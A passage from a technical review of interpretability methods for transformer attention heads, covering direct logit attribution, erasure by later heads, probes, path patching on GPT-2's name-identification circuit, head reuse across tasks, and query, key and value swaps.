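They leave out the normalisation. In their illustration, the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower and the right answer is "Yuki". One head attends to "Eiffel Tower" with a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another attends with a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3. Ranking heads by attention would place the first head above the second.

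A head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the relevant passage minus the contribution from an equal length of the surrounding text. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with an average query lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, from 0.401 to 0. Disabling the 50 heads that ranked highest on an earlier attention-based score left it at 0.292.

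That earlier score differs from theirs in other ways too, so Gema and colleagues repeated their own procedure using $A_{ij}$ in place of $\phi_j$. On Qwen3-8B, the attention version left a ROUGE-L of 0.148. Scoring outputs picked important heads more reliably overall, but the two versions did about equally well on two of the six models, and attention did better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left a ROUGE-L of 0.118, against 0.369 for the output version.

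Direct logit attribution also misses most of the heads that activation patching identifies. On Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten heads with the highest attribution scores were also among the ten with the largest effects under patching. This is expected if many heads act through later components, because direct logit attribution doesn't measure those indirect effects.

### When later heads erase the output

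Direct logit attribution also overstates the importance of a head whose output later heads erase, as in the earlier numerical example. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. They tracked how much of each component's output remains in the stream, using the projection ratio

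$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is the component's output and $a$ the stream at some later point. A value of 1 means that $b$ is still fully present, and 0 that nothing of it remains along that direction. If $a$ is another component's output instead, a negative value means that this component writes in the opposite direction.

For head 2 of the first layer, the median ratio was about 1 after the head wrote, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction to the early head's output, and together they cancel 90.7% of it.

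The six erasing heads might have written in that direction regardless of the early head's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the erasing heads' value inputs but left it in place for every other component. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the erasing heads' median ratios moved close to zero. So these heads do erase the early head's output, as Elhage and colleagues had suspected, by reading it through their values and writing its negative.

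Direct logit attribution counts the early head's output and its erasure as two separate contributions. Janiak and colleagues compared these contributions over 30 texts, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on the early head. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the erasing heads canceled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

They also looked for prompts on which the method would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model scores "bottom" 1.07 higher than "top", and the method attributes part of this difference to the early head. But when they gave that head inputs from 300 unrelated texts, its attribution for "bottom" over "top" stayed the same, so its output happens to favour "bottom" whatever the text. The attributions of four other heads that scored highly on their test prompts changed a great deal under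 the same treatment.

Two errors combine here. First, comparing the head's output with zero counts a constant output as a contribution. Comparing it with the head's output on another prompt would give a direct effect near zero. Second, the method leaves out indirect effects such as the erasure. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers to deal with the constant part, and adding activation patching to capture the indirect effects.

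Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, but erasure also occurs in larger models. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama models and Qwen3, one or a few late blocks cancel the enormous values that early MLPs write. These values come from MLPs rather than heads, but an attribution of the MLPs' output would have the same problem.

### Probes

A probe can detect signals that direct logit attribution misses because they don't resemble any token. A probe is a small model, often a single matrix, that an experimenter trains to predict some property of the input from an internal vector. If it succeeds on new inputs, the property can be decoded from that vector. But the probe's matrix comes from the experimenter's training, and the network may not have a component with a similar matrix.

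Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts between one and ten objects in simple images. The model computes its answer from the final vector at an extra token, the CLS token, much as a language model uses the last token. Huang and Chang trained linear probes for the count at the CLS token and at image patches containing an object, and patched the vectors at those positions between images with different counts.

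By the middle layers, the probe at the CLS token was more than 90% accurate, but patching that token changed the model's answer only in the final layers. Probes recovered the count poorly from the object patches in the middle layers, yet patching one of them there could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on the object patches, but patching them had no effect.

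We would expect the last result if no later head carries information from the object patches to the CLS token. Huang and Chang preliminarily suggest that heads in the middle layers are still reading from object patches and writing into the CLS token, so a patched CLS vector soon receives new information from the unpatched image. Moving an object vector from an image with three objects into an image with one object raised the answer to 2 but never to 3, so the patched object vectors evidently don't hold an exact count.

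These are probes of whole residual streams. A single head's output has the same gap between what information can be decoded and what is used, and there one can measure the gap against the head's attention.

### Pointer heads and writer heads

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, made this comparison in models that take images and text. They studied the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Each model has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads.

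Park and colleagues used test prompts that each contain five or six photographs separated by unrelated text. Each prompt then asks, for example, which of four captions best describes the image with a zebra. Only one photograph shows a zebra, but all four captions mention one, so the model must find the right photograph before it can choose a caption. The researchers examined every head at the last mention of "zebra" on 6,000 such prompts.

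Their first criterion adds up a head's attention weights over the patches of each image and takes the image with the highest total as the head's prediction. They compute the weights directly from the outputs of the query and key matrices, so the totals only approximate the model's attention. Heads whose predictions are often correct are pointer heads. The best head in each model was correct 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing, while the median head was correct about 20% of the time. Head 10 of layer 21 was the best in all four models.

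The second criterion uses the head's output, or more exactly the mixture of values $r_p$ at the chosen token $p$, before the output matrix. For each head, Park and colleagues trained a small retriever to match this vector to the right image. The score of image $k$ is

$$s_k = \cos\left(F r_p,\; G e_k\right)$$

where $e_k$ is the average of the image's patch vectors as they enter the language model, and $F$ and $G$ are the two matrices that training adjusts. A writer head is one whose retriever often picks the right image from a pool of 1,200. The best retrievers succeeded 47% to 60% of the time.

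Park and colleagues then took the top 100 heads under each criterion. Depending on the model, 35 to 47 heads were on both lists. That is less than half of each list, but two unrelated rankings would share only about 9 heads, so the criteria are related. Heads with similar pointer scores could have very different writer scores. Among heads that pointed correctly 30% to 40% of the time, the writer score at the 90th percentile was about four times the score at the 10th.

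They tested which heads the models use on another benchmark, with questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?". They set the outputs of up to 30 heads to zero, from the first mention of the sofa to the end of the prompt. Averaged over the four models, removing ten or more heads did the most damage when those heads were on both lists. Removing heads that were only on the writer list did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing heads that were only on the pointer list did an intermediate amount of damage, but this varied widely between models. In InternVL3.5-8B, when the prompt had five or more images, removing 25 or more of these pointer-only heads did at least as much damage as removing the same number of heads that were on both lists.

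The pattern was clearest in a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table shows its change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing the same number of random heads.

| Images in prompt | Accuracy with all heads | Heads removed | On both lists | Pointer list only | Writer list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1% | 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 76.1% | 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
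| 5 | 68.5% | 5 | −10.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 30 | −15.6 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 63.7% | 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 63.7% | 30 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

With more images, accuracy approaches the 50% expected from guessing, which leaves less room for it to fall.

Park and colleagues conclude that the heads that matter most both point to the right image and write information about it. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two properties, because heads on both lists also tend to be stronger pointers than heads on the pointer list alone. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five heads removed from the group on both lists have pointer ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, while the first five on the pointer list alone have ranks 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. In Qwen3-VL-8B the gap is smaller (1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 against 4, 5, 7, 8 and 12).

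The trained retriever does show that a head's output contains information about the target image. Park and colleagues checked that this information includes the object itself. They retrained the retrievers on image regions and made them choose among regions showing the same kind of object. Using the outputs of the top 100 heads, the retrievers chose correctly 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for guessing. For heads that are only on the writer list, the retriever did about as well with just the part of the output that came from the target image's patches as with the whole output, so these heads do read the image. They attend to it two to four times as much as random heads in the same layers, but not enough to make the pointer list.

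The retriever's success does not show that the model uses this information, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. $F$ can pick out any direction in the head's output, including ones that no later component reads. Even the median head's retriever found the right image 8% to 10% of the time, roughly a hundred times the chance rate, so almost every head's output contains some trace of the target. A low score does not show that the information is absent, since a linear map may miss information in a more complicated form.

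A "writer head" in this sense is defined by what its output contains, whereas a signal-writing head is defined by how its output affects the answer, so finding the first does not identify the second. Setting outputs to zero cannot identify signal-writing heads either, because it measures only the total effect. The model may still use writer-only heads even though removing them has little effect, since other heads may carry the same information.

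### Describing attention as moving features

All of these methods treat the head as the unit. A group at Anthropic questioned this in 2025, in a report that they ask readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained a replacement for an attention layer, the multitoken transcoder, whose units are features that move between tokens. It works in three steps:

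1. An encoder at each source token $j$ computes how active each feature is there, $a_f(j)$.
2. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns $A^{(h)}$ of the layer's real heads. This pattern carries the activation to the destination $i$:

$$b_f(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^{(h)}_{ij} \Big)\, a_f(j)$$

3. A decoder at the destination adds a fixed vector for each feature, scaled by $b_f(i)$.

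Training makes the sum of these vectors match what the real layer wrote while keeping few features active. We can read from the weights $c_{f,h}$ which heads carry a feature. So a single feature describes both what information moves and which tokens it moves between.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features were easy to interpret. One attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mostly on heads the group already knew to be induction heads, which suggests that the method recovers known structure.

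They then restricted each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. They take this as moderate evidence that models spread one function over several heads. Functions may also extend over several layers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes vectors as sums of a few features, needed about half as many active features to describe the values of two layers together as to describe them separately.

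If this is right, labels such as "readout head" can be too coarse even for a single task. A head might carry one feature that the unembedding reads and another that only a later head reads, and share both features with neighbouring heads. Its direct and indirect effects would then each be a sum over several functions.

The transcoder uses the original heads' attention patterns, so it cannot explain why those heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues point out that when a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options, the interesting computation is the choice of which option to attend to. They tried to explain attention patterns with pairs of query and key features. In almost every version, nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features. The simplest kind of pair did not reproduce the original patterns well.

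## Tracing a head's effect along separate paths

Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, because every later component responds to the changed stream. To separate the direct effect from the indirect one, a researcher has to let the change reach one later component and keep it from the others. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to do this and used it to find out how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names.

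### The procedure

The experimenter needs an original prompt and a comparison prompt, and chooses a sender and a receiver. The sender is a head. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the last token's final residual vector, which feeds the unembedding. One measurement takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
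2. Run it on the comparison prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from step 2. Hold all other heads at their outputs from step 1, whatever their inputs now are. Let the MLPs and normalisations recompute. Record the vector that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the original prompt a last time. Overwrite only the receiver with the recorded vector, let everything after it compute as usual, and read off the logit difference.

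Step 3 isolates the path by freezing the outputs of the heads between sender and receiver, which would otherwise respond to the changed stream and pass the change on. In step 4 the sender has its original output again, so any change in the logits must have come through the receiver.

If the receiver is the final residual vector, the drop in the logit difference is the head's direct effect. If the receiver is a later head's queries, the drop is the part of the indirect effect that passes through them.

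Wang and colleagues use "direct" slightly more loosely than the earlier formula. Because MLPs recompute in step 3, an effect that runs from the head through an MLP to the unembedding counts as direct. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference straight through the unembedding, 0.5 through an MLP, and 0.8 through the queries of a later head. Their method gives a direct effect of 1.5. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses a variant that freezes every component off the tested path, including the MLPs, which would give 1.0. Both figures are valid, but a head that mainly feeds an MLP could be classified as a readout head in one study and a signal-writing head in the other. In a real model, the separate effects also may not add up to the total, because the softmax and the MLPs can make them interact.

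Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path starts from its own copy of the input. For a model with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream, the result is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are the same prompt, this computes the same output as the ordinary model. To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ wrote, the experimenter changes only the prompt in $x_3$ and checks whether the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt all the paths that a hypothesis leaves out and expect the output to change little, as in their test of the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues instead corrupt one path and look for a drop.

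### From "John" to "Mary" in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The comparison prompts used the same sentence with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so nothing marks any of them as the answer.

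They searched backwards from the output. First they path-patched every head to the logits, then every head to the inputs of the heads they had just found, and so on. The main heads of the resulting circuit are these, in the order in which information passes through them:

| Class | Heads | Reads from | Writes into | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | first "John" | "went" | keys of the induction heads |
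| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | first "John" | second "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | "went" | second "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | second "John" | "to" | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" | "to" | unembedding |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "Mary" | "to" | unembedding |

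The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the name that occurs twice.

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to the word after it, "went". The induction heads find "went" because the previous-token heads have written there that "John" came before. When Wang and colleagues path-patched every earlier head into the induction heads' keys at "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 lowered the logit difference most. In the usual induction circuit, the induction heads would then promote "went" as the next word. That doesn't help here, and their output matters only because the S-inhibition heads read it.

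None of these heads writes at the last token, so none can affect the answer directly. The S-inhibition heads move the information to the last token, "to". From there, they give an average of 51% of their attention to the second "John". Path-patching the duplicate-token and induction heads into the S-inhibition heads' values lowered the logit difference. The duplicate-token heads seemed to have the opposite effect through the same S-inhibition heads' keys. Measuring only their total effect would not have revealed this.

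The name movers attend from "to" to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and have the largest positive direct effects of all heads. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the stream at various names after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The name itself was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers are therefore readout heads, as are the two negative name movers, which attend to names and lower their logits. One of these two, head 10.7, is the copy-suppression head described earlier.

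### What the S-inhibition heads write

The S-inhibition heads write at the last token, so they could affect the logits directly, but they weren't among the few late heads with large direct effects. They changed the answer through the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four heads to those queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

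A head could bring this about by writing at least two kinds of information. It could write the name to avoid, "John", so that the name movers attend less to that name wherever it appears. Or it could write the position to avoid, so that they attend less to the second of the two names at the start, whichever name it is. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal.

To separate them, they ran the model on altered sentences, saved the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, and patched these into the run on the original sentence. The table shows the alterations applied to the example. The logit differences are averages over their whole dataset. A positive value means the model still gives the original sentence's correct name a higher logit than the wrong one.

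| Sentence that supplied the S-inhibition outputs | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, John gave" (original) | John | second | 3.55 |
| "When Lisa and Tom …, Tom gave" | Tom | second | 2.45 |
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave" | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | John | first | −0.99 |
| "When Tom and Lisa …, Tom gave" | Tom | first | −1.96 |
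| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | Mary | first | −3.16 |

In the second row, the patched vectors come from a sentence that contains neither "Mary" nor "John", yet the model still scores "Mary" 2.45 higher than "John". The S-inhibition heads must therefore have supplied a pointer rather than the name itself, and the name movers used it to copy "Mary" from the original sentence. In the fourth row, the two signals conflict. The token signal steers the name movers away from "John", and the position signal steers them away from the first name, which is "Mary" in the original sentence. The model now scores "John" higher, so the position signal is stronger.

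Set $S_{pos}$ to 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ to 1, 0 or −1 for the original, an unrelated or the opposite name. Then the six values roughly follow

$$LD \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

with an average error of about 7% of the original logit difference.

This was ordinary activation patching of all four heads together, so the table shows total effects. Wang and colleagues chose it because later name movers respond to what earlier ones write, and freezing heads would have hidden that response. To link the effect to the name movers, they also checked the name movers' attention. The two signals together accounted for the whole average difference between attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

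The position signal comes mostly from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed only the names, it fell less than 8% as much as it did with the S-inhibition heads. The token signal must therefore come from elsewhere, probably from the name itself at the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads attend.

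They were less sure how the model represents the position. Adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57, against 3.56 without it), so the model wasn't relying on absolute position in the text. They expected it to use the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a simpler representation by splitting the output of the fifth attention layer (counting from zero) into features and removing these one at a time. Three features clearly affected the logit difference, and all three seemed to respond to a repeated name according to whether its earlier mention came before or after "and".

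To test this without the autoencoder, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. These sentences had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0%. When they instead used sentences that differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and", it kept 43%. So the position signal mostly encodes which side of "and" the name was on. Induction heads could produce this signal by ordinary copying, since they attend to "and" if the repeated name came first and to some other word if it came second.

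The token signal may also be less specific than its name suggests. *Weights Read and Write Features* confirms the route from head 8.6 to the attention pattern of name mover 9.6. In its example sentence, a weight component involved in the name-mover step suppresses the prediction of a male name and promotes the prediction of a female name. That is enough to choose between "Mary" and "John", but it would not help to choose between "Mary" and "Anna".

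A toy model shows why name movers need such a signal. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trains a one-layer model with a single head on a simplified version of the task. The head learns to copy names from the prompt, but it attends about equally to both and gives each a probability of about 0.5. No earlier head has written into the stream from which it computes its query, so the query contains no information about which name to leave out.

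### How much the circuit explains

The full circuit has 26 heads, including some weaker ones and the backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are missing. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on comparison prompts with the same template. The remaining heads produced a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the original.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers came even closer to the original value, within 0.1, although it leaves out heads that the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that the measure compares averages, so a circuit that does too well on some sentences and too badly on others can still score highly.

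Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the two should then have similar logit differences. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets that left them up to 3.09 apart. Those sets mixed heads of several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues also did not investigate what the MLPs contribute. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all except the first destroyed the behaviour.

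A test on new sentences supports the main mechanism. If the model rules out a name because it has occurred twice, repeating the right name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the part where John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, this happened 0.4% of the time, close to the 0.7% on the original sentences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

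### What the results depend on

Like activation patching, path patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. The position signal can steer a query towards one name only if the keys at the two names also differ by position. But the comparison prompts keep the word order, so those keys carry the same position information in both runs, and patching them would show little. Wang and colleagues did not patch the name movers' keys, because they expected these to hold little information about the task.

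As with the number-recognising head in the earlier example, the choice of comparison prompt can change which heads appear to matter. A comparison prompt with three unrelated names removes both the fact that a name repeats and the information about which name it is. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the method with a pair of sentences that differ only in which of the two names is repeated. A head that only signalled that some name had occurred twice would write the same thing in both sentences, so it would show up in a comparison with three unrelated names but not in this one.

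The results also depend on how finely the researcher divides the paths. The token and position signals both travel from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, so path patching treats them as one path. Researchers needed specially built sentences to separate the two signals. Dividing more finely isn't always practical, because the number of paths grows very quickly with depth. A set of paths that reproduces the behaviour may also still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them reproduces the output exactly, so a hypothesis that leaves out the rest would pass the test.

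Finally, researchers must decide how large a head's effect must be for it to be included in the circuit. Wang and colleagues chose this threshold by inspecting the results. *APP* (2025) describes an automatic version that sets the threshold from the standard deviation of the patching effects and makes it stricter for heads further from the receiver. Such rules make the choice repeatable, but they still exclude a head whose effect is just below the threshold, along with everything that acts only through that head.

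### The same heads on another task

If "S-inhibition head" describes a lasting role, these heads should do the same job when the task changes. Merullo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model than GPT-2 Small. They first repeated the study of names and found the same classes of heads, but the negative mover head had a different effect. In GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers work against the right answer. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative mover head, 19.1, attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model answer correctly more than any other head does.

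Their second task was Colored Objects. After a solved example, each prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Path patching showed much the same sequence of steps. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, heads in the middle layers bring information to the last token, and mover heads copy a colour from the list. When Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage, 25 of 32 heads (78%) were the same as for the names. The overlap was much lower with a task about comparing years. Of the 18 components that mattered in that task, only 3 were also in the circuit for names and 4 in the circuit for colours.

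The main difference is in the heads that control the movers' queries. On the new task, these are heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which attend to the object the question asks about. They direct the movers towards the right colour, whereas their counterparts on the earlier task direct them away from the wrong name. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

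The three inhibition heads of GPT-2 Medium were still active, but they attended to right and wrong colour words alike, and to the answer of the solved example. They were slightly harmful, as patching them raised the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

Merullo and colleagues then forced these three heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

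| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

The gain from 19.1 can be explained without a circuit, because this head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. One of the inhibition heads, 12.3, also lowers logits directly, but not by enough to account for the gain from the inhibition heads. Most of that gain came through the movers, which attended 8.7% less to the wrong colours on average and contributed about three times as much to the right answer.

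The experimenters had to know the right answer to choose the wrong colours, so the model could not have made this correction by itself. But the experiment does show that the inhibition heads' effect on the movers carried over to a very different prompt. What the inhibition heads attend to did not carry over, and they were of no use without the right input. Calling them shared between the tasks correctly describes which heads are active but is misleading about what they contribute.

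### Roles in newer models

The sparse-autoencoder study of GPT-2 Small gives another reason to tie roles to tasks. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most strongly associated with each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different things. Head 10.2, for example, is a backup name mover in the circuit above, but elsewhere it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses. Removing it raised the loss on the digit and web-address tasks more than removing any other head in its layer did.

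Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, changed the task while keeping the information in the prompt fixed. They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt lists which of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C are present. One instruction asks whether both arrows on the path from A through B to C are present, and another asks about the direct arrow from A to C. For each instruction, they shifted one head's output by a fixed amount and measured how far the outputs of later heads moved.

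In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the first instruction to the second more than doubled the influence of one head on a later one, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Its influence on another head went from −0.0145 to 0.0010. These figures include effects that pass through other components, so they don't show which path changed.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett also switched the task without changing the prompt. When the instruction asked about the first arrow, adding a vector to the residual stream in an early layer made the model answer about the second. Together, this edit and its reverse changed the answer on all 512 prompts where the two arrows call for different answers. Two later heads also changed what they responded to. In Gemma, the share of their response that depended on the second arrow rose by 79 percentage points for one head and 97 for the other. Yet in both models, restoring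 either head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither head did much to determine the answer by itself.

Other recent studies disagree on how many heads tasks share, partly because they count different things. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompting with examples and prompting with instructions on the same task, and reports that 73% of the relevant heads are the same. It also notes that a shared head may produce different outputs in different tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to reuse what is in their prompt. Its searches on different relations return different sets of heads, but with a strong common core. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds only three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits of all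 six tasks, and one of them behaves as an attention sink.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to heads based on their attention patterns and finds that 77% to 87% of heads keep their label when the sample of inputs changes. Between 35% and 63% of heads in its models are attention sinks, which may be easier to label consistently than other heads. The labels also describe where a head attends, which can reveal little about its effect, as the inhibition heads of GPT-2 Medium show.

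The circuit for names is different in other models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) repeats the task in several models of about a billion parameters. The heads that matter vary from model to model, as expected, because their numbering is arbitrary. The type of attention pattern that carries the causal signal also varies, so a researcher can't find the equivalent of an S-inhibition head in a new model just by looking for one that attends to the repeated name.

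## Swapping queries, keys and values

When a head writes different vectors on two prompts, it may be attending to different tokens or reading different information from the same tokens. Path patching into the queries of later heads, as in the study of GPT-2 Small, partly distinguishes these cases. Researchers can also swap one part of a head's computation (its query, keys, attention pattern or values) between two runs and leave the rest unchanged.

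### What each swap changes

The donor run supplies the vectors, and the recipient run receives them. The recipient's head writes $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O v_j$, and each swap changes one part of this sum.

| Swap | Attention pattern | Values | What a changed answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query at the destination | changes | same | The destination tokens hold different information about what to attend to |
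| Keys at the sources | changes | same | The sources match the same query differently |
| Attention pattern | becomes the donor's | same | The choice of sources matters, whether queries or keys cause it |
| Values at the sources | same | change | The head brings back something else from the same places |

In a value swap, the experimenter keeps the recipient's attention weights, so with the donor's values $v'_j$ the head writes

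$$h_i + W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

If swapping a head's queries, keys or values leaves the answer unchanged, the swapped part may not matter, or it may be the same in both runs. A head can't write anything without values, so a value swap with no effect shows only that the two runs' values don't differ in a way that matters for the answer.

The effects of separate swaps also don't add up to the effect of swapping the head's whole output. With the donor's pattern $A'$, the full difference is

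$$h'_i - h_i = W_O \sum_j \Big[ (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,v_j + A_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j) + (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})(v'_j - v_j) \Big]$$

Suppose the right answer is at the first of two sources in the recipient and at the second in the donor, with a wrong answer at the other source. In both runs, the head's attention weight is 0.9 on the right answer and 0.1 on the wrong one. Per unit of attention, the right answer's value adds 2 to the logit difference and the wrong one's subtracts 2. The head contributes $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$ in both runs, so swapping its output changes nothing. Swapping only the pattern gives −1.6, because the head now attends mostly to the wrong answer, and swapping only the values also gives −1.6. Each of these swaps lowers the logit difference by 3.2, and the interaction term of 6.4 cancels their sum.

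An experimenter can avoid this confusion by choosing prompts that share one ingredient, or prompts where each swap should produce a different answer. The recent studies use both kinds of prompt.

### Assembling a word from its pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found an effect carried almost entirely by values. They studied how Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, reassembles a word split into several tokens. They took words that have their own token, split them artificially, and compared the residual stream at the last piece with the stream at the whole-word token. In layer 30 of 32, the cosine similarity between the two is 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or". When the model reassembles a word badly, it often continues as if the last piece began a new word.

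They formed 6,409 pairs like this one, in which only the first piece differs, and patched vectors from the successful run into the failed one. Patching the output of all attention heads in layer 1 (counting from zero) at "or" closed 53% of the gap in similarity to "poor", more than patching any other single component. After this patch, the model's most likely next token matched the one after the whole word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Patching in these heads' output from an unrelated word gave only 3.9%.

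Three heads accounted for most of this. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and all three together closed 39%, more than the sum of the two. When Busigin and Pinter swapped each component separately, the values at the first piece produced almost the entire effect, while swapping queries, keys or attention patterns made a negligible difference.

The design favours this outcome to some extent. Both runs have the same token at the destination, so its query can differ only through what layer 0 has written there. The head also has just three sources, a start marker and the two pieces, so the first piece could hardly be in a different place. The result shows that these heads carry the identity of the first piece, but not how they would select among several candidate tokens in a longer text.

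When two words share the first piece, as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od" do, the heads at the last piece write nearly the same vector, and patching their output closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. The output of the three heads has a cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. They are therefore signal-writing heads that bring information about the first piece to the MLP, which combines it with the last piece.

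Longer words need their middle pieces to relay information from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the streams at all the middle pieces of five-piece words, similarity to the whole word fell by as much as 21%. The middle pieces themselves were the same in both runs, so the drop came from what they had read from the first piece. This relay is an example of V-composition.

### Keys and values in several layers

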